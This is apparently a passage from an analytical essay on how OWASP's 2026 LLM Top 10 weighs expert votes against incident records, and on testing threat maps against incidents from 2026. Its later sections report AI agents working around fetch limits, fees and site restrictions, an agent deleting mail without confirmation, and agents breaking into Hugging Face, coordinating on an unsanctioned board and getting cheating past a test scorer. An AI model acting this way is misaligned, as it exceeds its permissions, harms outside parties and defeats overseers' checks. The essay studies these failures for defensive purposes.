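OWASP looked for a similar mismatch when it made the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking. The votes and the records differed sharply in two places. If the voters were wrong there, a company that fills in its map by asking its own experts may make the same mistakes.

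### How OWASP made the ranking

ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, gives the fullest account of the method and quotes Steve Wilson, the list's founder. The project drew its records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. It then built programs, called classifiers, to assign each record to a category. They sorted 6,639 records, or 86 percent. The other 1,075 didn't contain enough detail to classify.

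Practitioners' votes carry the remaining three-quarters of the weight. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They gave incident data enough weight to move an entry by a tier where votes and incidents differ widely, but not enough to rewrite the whole list.

ReversingLabs and two other vendors, Invicti and Citadelo, report these totals and weights but no formula, no count for each category and no error rate for the classifiers. The formula matters, because a plain average of ranks would have produced a different winner. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the records. Invicti reports that votes and records fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, presumably at second place. With lower scores ranking higher, the averages would be:

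prompt injection: (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5

sensitive information disclosure: (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 2

Disclosure would then have taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores instead of ranks, so a large lead in the vote could make up for a low incident count. If so, the top of the list depends on the size of that lead.

### How far each category moved

Vendors' summaries disagree about which category rose most, but the two lists settle it.

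| Category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
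| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb, although its own list shows unbounded consumption rising further. Citadelo gets this right.

These movements don't measure the effect of the incident data, because the voters may have changed their minds since 2025 and OWASP also redefined some categories. For example, it widened unbounded consumption to cover attacks that run up a service's costs as well as attacks that make it unavailable. Separating these causes would require the 2026 ranking by votes alone. Excessive agency might have reached third place without the incident data, since votes and records both put it high.

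Advait Patel, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes improper output handling's fall in the ranking to other risks becoming more urgent. That can't fully explain the fall, because all five categories below it in 2025 overtook it, including two that themselves slipped a place.

### The two disagreements

The votes and the incident data differ most on prompt injection. Practitioners voted it the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. At least ten other categories must therefore have had more incidents. Prompt injection's rank depends partly on how finely OWASP divided the categories, and merging some of them could have brought it into the top ten with the same incident data.

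Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the expert vote but near the top in the incident records, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. It finished seventh. OWASP's explanation is that false answers now do more damage because software acts on them. A model that invents a software flaw can file an urgent ticket and waste an engineer's time, and an agent with more permissions might try to fix it itself.

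The voters' profession may also have affected the result. Security practitioners spend their time on attackers, and may see a chatbot that invents a refund policy as a problem for the customer-service team. The online shop's map had no control for invented policies at any layer, and its security team would probably have voted the same way. The incident data here is a good reason for a company to review again a row its experts would leave until last.

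OWASP argues that prompt injection has a low incident count because teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. It calls this the defense effect. But OWASP takes the high count for misinformation as a sign that voters underestimated that risk. By the same reasoning, the low count for prompt injection could mean that voters overestimated it.

### Testing the defense effect

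The argument is sound as arithmetic. Leaving aside mistakes in classification, the number of recorded incidents is:

recorded incidents = attempts × share not blocked × share of successes reported

Suppose victims report half of all successful attacks. One threat has 1,000 attempts a year, and defences block 99 percent of them. Another has 50 attempts a year, and defences block 20 percent of them.

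heavily defended threat: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 records

lightly defended threat: 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 records

The threat with 20 times as many attempts has a quarter as many records. A company that saw only the records might switch off its defences against that threat, and if every company did so, the 5 records would become 500.

But the example works only if defences block 99 percent of attempts across all the systems under attack. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts hit systems that block 99 percent, and the other 100 hit systems that block half. The strong systems let through 9 attacks and the weak ones 50. If half of those 59 are reported, the threat leaves about 30 records, more than the lightly defended threat does. A few weak systems can therefore remove the effect, and attackers tend to look for them.

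Weak systems are probably not rare. Few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had documented defences against prompt injection, and Maiorano's simple filter let most injections through. However, some current models resist prompt injection very well.

Wilson's comments make the explanation harder to accept. ReversingLabs reports him as saying that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences should be losing ground. Both claims can be true only if most injections that get past a model still cause no harm, for example because the agent lacks permission to open another customer's account. "Blocked" would have to include those cases. That is possible, and OWASP recommends limiting agents' permissions in this way, but incident records can't confirm it because failed attacks rarely enter public databases.

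### Four ways to get five records

The same low count has at least three other possible explanations. They are easier to compare when the formula includes the share of records that are labeled correctly. All the figures here are invented.

| Explanation | Attempts | Blocked | Successful attacks | Reported | Labelled correctly | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 50% | 100% | 5 |
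| Few attacks | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| Under-reporting | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 2.5% | 100% | 5 |
| Misclassification | 1,000 | 96% | 40 | 50% | 25% | 5 |

A company would respond differently to each explanation. If defences are strong, it should keep them. If attacks are few, it could spend the money elsewhere. If incidents are under-reported or misclassified, many more attacks succeed than the records show, so it may need better defences.

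**Misclassification** has the best evidence behind it. An injection is usually the start of an incident, and the damage that follows may belong to another category. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied security advisories on GitHub, the notices that developers publish about flaws in their software. Two people independently labelled 100 advisories with OWASP's 2025 categories, using more than one label where necessary. They gave 18 the label prompt injection. Of those, 10 also had the label excessive agency, 10 had improper output handling, and 7 had both:

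10 + 10 − 7 = 13

So at least 13 of the 18 records also belonged to a category that describes the consequence of the injection. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one label and chose the consequence, they would have counted at most 5 of the 18 as prompt injection.

The wording of the records could mislead a classifier too. Shifat and colleagues describe a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text analysis, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. Its official label, code injection, is accurate but doesn't mention the model. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved.

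MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that checks automated labels against experts' consensus. It warns that language models sometimes invent details when they classify incidents. OWASP's classifiers need the same check. An error rate of 10 percent would put about 660 of the 6,639 records in the wrong category, enough to move a small category several places in the ranking. People could relabel a random sample of a few hundred records, recording cause and consequence separately. They should also examine some of the 1,075 discarded records, since reports of injections may lack detail more often than other reports.

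Under-reporting is plausible because a victim may never learn the cause. If the shop's agent reads a false note and pays an undeserved refund, the shop will at most notice missing money. Without a log of what the agent read, nobody could trace the loss to an injection. A company that does find the cause in its own chatbot has little reason to publish an advisory, because it has no software update to send to others.

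Compulsory reports would help to test this explanation. Since September 11, 2026, the European Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). If injections made up a much larger share of those reports than of the public databases, that would suggest under-reporting. However, the law covers products, not how a company sets up an agent, so an injection that succeeded because of the company's own settings might still go unreported.

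There may be few recorded incidents of prompt injection because there are **few attacks**. This explanation would count most against OWASP's vote. Criminals may still find it easier to use stolen passwords than hidden instructions. Companies could test this by pooling their logs of attempted injections, or by running decoy agents and counting the attacks they receive. If well-defended and poorly defended agents both had few attempts and few incidents, defences wouldn't explain the low number of incidents.

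Injections hidden in images, audio and video could help test whether strong defences explain the low count for text injections. Invicti describes them as a growing threat that most systems don't defend against. If defences are the explanation, these injections should succeed more often per attempt and leave more records. If they are attempted often but still leave few records, under-reporting or misclassification becomes more likely.

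### How the choice of records changes the ranking

A ranking of incidents also depends on where the records come from. Shifat and colleagues found supply chain problems in 44 of their 100 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. None concerned misinformation, though the packages may still have produced false answers. An advisory tells users about a package flaw that an update can usually fix, and a false answer is seldom that kind of flaw. Using advisories probably also raises the supply chain figure, because every advisory concerns software that other developers install.

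The AI Incident Database, which records harm, gives almost the opposite picture. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides AI threats into nine domains and sorts 133 cases from the database into them.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

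Huwyler's closest category to misinformation is "unreliable outputs", though it also includes unsafe content. Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of how much the mix of sources matters.

| Share of records from the harm database | Misinformation | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 40% |
| 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 90% | 24% | 9% |

Misinformation ranks above supply chain once about two-thirds of the records come from the harm database. That exact share means little, because the studies use different categories and only Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels. Still, choosing different databases could reverse the order of the two risks without any change in what happened. Misinformation ranks high in OWASP's records, which suggests that the harm database supplied a good share of them.

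The sources also record different kinds of event. A vulnerability database lists flaws, including ones that researchers found before any attacker did, while a harm database lists cases in which people were harmed. Adding their entries together counts a flaw that hurt nobody the same as an incident with victims.

Huwyler's result seems to support OWASP's finding on misinformation, but OWASP may have used some of the same incidents. The result can't settle the question about prompt injection because Huwyler's misuse domain combines injection with deepfakes, disinformation and staff using AI without permission, without separate counts for each. Leung and colleagues' companion study found deepfake fraud to be the most frequent recent threat, so deepfakes may account for much of that domain.

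The study describes its incidents inconsistently. In the methods section, they date from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and bias are the most common. In the results section, they date from May 30 to November 17, 2025, and misuse is the most common. Huwyler also reports no second coder, whereas Shifat and colleagues measured how well their two coders agreed.

Huwyler also presents the classification of all 133 incidents as validation of the taxonomy. The classification shows only that each incident fits somewhere, which is easy when domains are as broad as misuse. A taxonomy with two categories, "attack" and "accident", could also classify every incident, but it would be useless for choosing controls.

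Like OWASP, Huwyler explains low incident counts without concluding that the risks are low. Huwyler suggests that companies rarely disclose bias and drift because these are often internal failures. This may well be true, but if every low count is explained this way, incident data can never be evidence against a category. OWASP and Huwyler would both have a stronger case if they had said in advance what result would change their minds.

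### Why a ranking doesn't test a map

OWASP compared the threats practitioners fear with the incidents recorded in databases, across the whole field. A coverage matrix, by contrast, shows which threats a single organization claims to have controls for. Testing that claim would require knowing what each victim's matrix looked like before the incident.

OWASP's list ranks incidents without using any information about the victims' controls. Suppose the records include 100 successful prompt injections. The list would be the same whether all 100 victims had left the prompt injection row of their control maps empty or 70 had marked it as covered. In the first case, the map would have been an excellent warning. In the second, if 70 percent of all companies in the field mark that row as covered, the mark made no difference.

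The list also does not account for how many systems each category could affect. A category with 500 incidents among a million systems poses less risk to each system than one with 50 incidents among a thousand. Most language-model applications can produce a false answer, but only those with a search index can have a flaw in that index. A company with such an index needs to know the incident rate among similar systems, which may be high even though vector weaknesses rank ninth.

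The 2026 list is untested even as a forecast for the whole field, because OWASP used the incidents to make it. OWASP could save the voters' ranking and the incident ranking separately, then check a year later which better matches new incidents. Taking the new incidents from the same databases would favor the incident ranking, because a threat that victims rarely report this year will probably be rarely reported next year too. A fair test would need another source, such as insurance claims.

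### What a proper test would need

A test of maps would begin with many companies that run similar agents. Each would give an outside group a dated copy of its map, showing the version of the threat list and whether each control was listed, deployed or tested. Nobody could change these copies afterwards. Otherwise, a company that lost money to false refunds might correct the cell for that threat to "empty", and the map would seem to have predicted the loss.

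The companies would also record their exposure, such as the number of conversations, documents read and tool calls. Suppose that over the next year hidden instructions cause these incidents:

| Cell for hidden instructions | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled | 40 million | 20 | 0.5 |
| Empty | 10 million | 15 | 1.5 |

The companies with a control had more incidents, but only because they handled four times as many conversations. Their rate per conversation was a third of the rate at companies without one.

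The outside group would decide beforehand what counts as an incident, and the people counting incidents wouldn't see the maps. The counters would also have to look for incidents themselves, because a company with good monitoring finds more of its own, and relying on what companies notice could make monitoring look harmful. For the online shop, auditors could check a random sample of refunds against the order records, whether or not the shop had noticed a problem.

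A forecast that uses the maps then has to be more accurate than a simple one that ignores them. If the rate across all companies was 0.7 incidents per million conversations in the previous year, multiplying that rate by each group's conversations predicts 28 incidents for the companies with a filled cell and 7 for those without. The actual counts are 20 and 15, so these predictions are wrong by 8 each, or 16 in total. Suppose a forecast that uses the maps, with its formula also fixed in advance, predicts 22 and 13. It is wrong by only 4 in total, so the maps made the forecast more accurate. The simple forecast is hard to beat. Among the web hosting companies in Woods and Seymour's review, size explained most of the variation in abuse, and security measures explained little more.

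Forecasting incidents separately from listed, deployed and tested controls would show which standard of evidence is worth paying for. If listed coverage predicted incidents no better than the number of conversations did, a company could stop reporting listed coverage.

The test would have to be large because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 10 percent of companies with an empty cell have an incident in a year, compared with 5 percent of those with a filled one. Researchers would need about 435 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few research groups could recruit 870 companies, but a platform operator that hosts thousands of agents already has data on their settings and traffic. It would still need a way to find incidents that its customers miss.

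A successful forecast wouldn't prove that the controls prevented anything, since careful companies may fill in more cells and also make fewer mistakes. An insurer could still use the forecast to set a price, but a company deciding whether to buy a filter needs to know what the filter itself changes. The platform could measure this by switching the filter on for a random half of its customers several months before the rest and comparing the two groups' incidents during those months.

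## Incidents of 2026 compared with the maps

A test like that would take a year or more and require maps that victims of incidents rarely publish. A rougher check is to ask the same four questions about individual public incidents. Did ATLAS or OWASP already list a matching threat? At which layer did the failure occur? Was a control present, and did it work? Would a map made earlier have shown the gap?

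### Two cases from OWASP's round-up

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes round-ups of attacks and failures involving generative AI. OWASP (2026) says its first-quarter round-up, which covers January 1 to April 11, is not designed to be exhaustive. According to Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents, the round-up contains eight incidents and maps each to both the 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications and the agentic list. OWASP (2025) released the agentic list in early December, so both lists were out before the two incidents described here.

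In the first incident, attackers targeted Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and January 2026, using Claude and ChatGPT to help study the agencies and write code to exploit software flaws. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, a summary by OWASP's project team, puts the exposed tax and voter data at about 150 gigabytes.

Claw Times reports that OWASP mapped this breach to excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. Sensitive information disclosure is accurate but would fit almost any data theft. Excessive agency fits poorly because it concerns tools and permissions that a model doesn't need, and these attackers wanted the models to have them.

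The larger difficulty is deciding whose map to check. Nothing in either account suggests that the attackers went through an AI system belonging to the agencies. The agencies could have mapped their own chatbots completely and still lost the data, because the relevant map was the one for their ordinary networks. An AI provider's map could include a row for customers who use its model to attack other people.

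The second incident had no attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, the agent that MITRE investigated, to manage an email inbox. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but the consultancy AHEAD reports that the agent deleted about 200 messages without confirming. Its context had filled up, and the instruction was lost when the software condensed the text to make room.

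Yue's control was a sentence in the agent's context. When that sentence disappeared, nothing at the output layer stopped the deletions. A map that recorded "agent asks before deleting" as deployed would have shown a filled cell, and might even have marked it as tested, since a short trial would have ended before the context filled up. The map would have revealed the gap only if it recorded where the control operated. A control in the mail program that blocks deletions until the owner clicks a button works regardless of how much text the agent has read.

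The round-up also lists flaws that researchers discovered alongside incidents that caused harm. Claw Times writes that someone exploited Google's Vertex AI platform, but SC Media describes a weakness that researchers found, in which an agent with too many default permissions could extract credentials. Adding up cases by category across quarters is also harder because OWASP aligned its third-quarter round-up to the renumbered 2026 lists, in which LLM06 no longer means excessive agency.

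### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the company's account of the attack.

| Date | What the attackers did | What is known about the controls |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team through a malicious search advertisement | Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team |
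| September | Posed as an employer and had a second engineer run malware on a work computer as an interview assignment | Security software on the computer missed it |
| October 20 | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one from June | Unknown |
| October 29 | Logged in to one of those computers and used credentials stolen from the other to run a script that emptied the wallets | The stolen credentials were enough to deploy the script |

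Accounts differ on how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by writing that the attackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The article's timeline gives the tool a smaller role, since the attackers used it to reach two developers' systems and relied on stolen credentials nine days later. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, focused on what staff can download and run on company laptops.

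Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a position between these views. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new element and says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." His view fits the timeline best. The tool still mattered, because it was part of the route from an engineer who was looking for a job to the people who ran the wallets. It is unknown whether the attackers could have found another route.

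The right cell depends on what the tool did for them, which is also unclear. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers for anyone who asked, the failure was excessive agency at the output layer. If it only accepted the second engineer's login, this was an ordinary stolen account. Speakeasy's *OWASP Agentic Top 10 explained* notes that an agent acting for a user carries that user's permissions, so the same break-in could involve both. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests access was at least part of the problem.

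A map restricted to AI threats would have addressed one of the four steps, and only if the tool was in the inventory, which it might not have been, since a company may pay less attention to an assistant for its own engineers than to one that customers see. Binance's map, if it had one, isn't public.

Two controls that Segal recommends would probably be missing from a map built on ATLAS or OWASP. One is to run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. The other is to promise in advance not to punish staff who report that they ran something suspicious while applying for another job. Without that promise, an engineer who suspects an infection has a reason to keep quiet. Segal had no information on whether anyone at Binance kept quiet, but the attackers were inside the wallet team's computers for at least nine days, and an early report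 would have been valuable.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. Nobody had hijacked Claude or asked it to do harm. Anthropic sorted its actions into four groups:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
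- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

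The link-shortening cases are the most useful for judging a map. The fetch tool had limits, so a map would have shown a control at the output layer, and that control would have been running. A tester might have requested a forbidden address directly, seen the tool refuse it, and marked the cell as tested. That test would have missed the indirect route Claude used to reach its pages.

In the other groups, the barrier or the weakness belonged to somebody else. For example, a website's fee is the website's control, so Anthropic's map would have no column for it. The website's own map might have a row for people who evade the fee, but its owner wouldn't necessarily expect an AI company's test to evade it. A company that runs an agent therefore needs rows for harm to outsiders, even if its own data and money are safe.

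In a more serious case that also began inside an AI company, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without an outsider directing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that agents had cooperated for days to get cheating past a test's scorer.

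### Lists built around attackers

A company can place these cases in ATLAS only by treating its own agent as the attacker, though ATLAS's descriptions of the acts often fit well enough. For example, *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an unofficial table that links frameworks, includes an ATLAS entry for destroying data through an agent's tools, which is what happened to Yue's inbox.

The problem arises earlier, when the company decides which techniques apply. If it asks who would want to delete its email through the agent, it may find no plausible culprit and remove the row. It would keep the row if it asked whether the agent could delete the email for any reason.

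OWASP covers these cases better. Its entries for excessive agency and rogue agents existed before Yue lost the messages, and excessive agency doesn't require an attacker. But it is easier to find a matching entry than a control for it, because many of the controls companies own inspect inputs. An input filter had nothing to detect in Yue's inbox or in Anthropic's tests, because the instructions were legitimate.

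Controls on actions don't have this weakness. Anthropic responded with one, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That removes the opportunity without changing how the model behaves. A business whose agent has to use the web can't do the same and would need narrower limits, such as a list of permitted sites or approval before the agent submits a form.

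The arithmetic of incidents changes too. With no attackers, the number of attempts depends on how much work the agent does and how often something gets in its way:

expected incidents = tasks × share that meet an obstacle × share where the agent works around it × share that controls fail to stop

Suppose an agent performs 100,000 tasks a year, meets an obstacle such as a fee or a blocked page in 2 percent of them, and improperly bypasses 1 percent of those obstacles. It would take 20 improper actions a year, or two if limits on its tools stopped 90 percent of them. These figures are invented, but a company could measure most of the real ones from its logs. It can't observe an attacker's plans in the same way, so these failures may be easier to forecast than attacks.

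They also need a different test, because there is no attack here for breach-and-attack simulation to run. A tester would instead give the agent ordinary work with obstacles in it and count how often it stops or asks for help.

Clearer information that a situation is real may not be enough to make a model stop. After earlier incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were milder, but some came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so an agent doing everyday work can also go past a restriction.

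### The answers side by side

The table applies the four questions to all five incidents. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle the answer.

| Incident | Matching threat listed beforehand | Layer where it failed | Control | Would an earlier map have shown the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | OWASP: yes, but a loose fit | The agencies' ordinary systems; details unknown | Unknown | Not a map of the agencies' AI systems |
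| Deleted inbox | OWASP: yes. ATLAS: only with an attacker | Context, then output | Present as an instruction; ineffective | Only if it recorded where the control operated |
| Binance theft | OWASP: yes, for the AI tool | Staff computers, the AI tool and deployment permissions | Security software present but ineffective; the AI tool's controls unknown | Unknown |
| Claude on real websites | OWASP: yes. ATLAS: only with the agent as attacker | Model and output | Fetch limits present but ineffective; others unknown | Probably not for the fetch limits, because the cell would have been filled |
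| Hugging Face break-in | OWASP: yes, as rogue agents | Coordination between agents; other layers unknown | Isolation present but ineffective | Unknown |

All five incidents fit an OWASP category, but none has a plain "yes" in the last column, partly because the victims' maps aren't public. In the two cases with enough detail to judge, the inbox and link-shortening incidents, a control existed and an ordinary map would have counted it. Both owners would have needed to know how the control worked and what would bypass it.

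### Matching in hindsight

Five matches out of five sounds impressive, but, as with Huwyler's taxonomy, broad categories make matches almost certain. Suppose each category on a list of ten is broad enough to fit one incident in five, and the fits are independent. The chance that an incident fits at least one category is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

With two such lists, or 20 categories, the chance of a match is 99 percent. Real categories overlap, which lowers these figures, but someone who already knows what happened can also stretch a category to fit, as with excessive agency in the Mexican breach. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS. If every incident has a match, a match can't show whether a company could have foreseen the threat.

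Excessive agency is an especially broad category. Speakeasy points out that it covers four categories in the agentic list: goal hijacking, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. Each needs a different control. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Some of that agreement may come from the category's breadth. An organization that had predicted "excessive agency" before each of these incidents would still not have known whether to limit a tool, isolate code or require approval.

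An empty cell can also match an incident by chance. In the online shop's map, 13 of the 22 applicable cells list no control, so an incident that fell in one of the 22 at random would fall in an empty cell 59 percent of the time. If five shops with the same map each had one random incident, at least four of the incidents would fall in empty cells about 32 percent of the time, and a reader could easily conclude afterwards that the empty cells had been a warning. Chance matches are even more likely if only tested controls count. Only three of the shop's cells have one, so a random incident would fall in a cell without a tested control 86 percent of the time.

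Almost all of this evidence leaves out incidents that controls prevented. Binance is a partial exception, because it said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. The FBI also blames a North Korean group for the Binance theft, though Constantin reports that North Korea denies it. If the theft was the 58th attack, Binance's defences had stopped 98 percent of the attacks, yet a case study of the theft records the same defences as ineffective. Neither description is enough to base a decision on. The 57 attacks may have been much simpler, and the one that succeeded cost $6.3 billion, although Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

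The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log agent misbehavior and investigate the causes of the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. If the logs also included actions that a control blocked, a company could calculate how often each control works instead of only listing its failures.

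Researchers could also make the matching less vulnerable to hindsight. They could give people a description of a system as it stood the day before an incident and ask them to name the three cells most likely to fail. On a map like the online shop's, three random picks would include the right cell 14 percent of the time, so a group that found it in half of the cases would have shown real foresight. The participants must not already know what happened, which rules out the Binance theft, but few people will have heard of most of the 7,000 entries in the public index.
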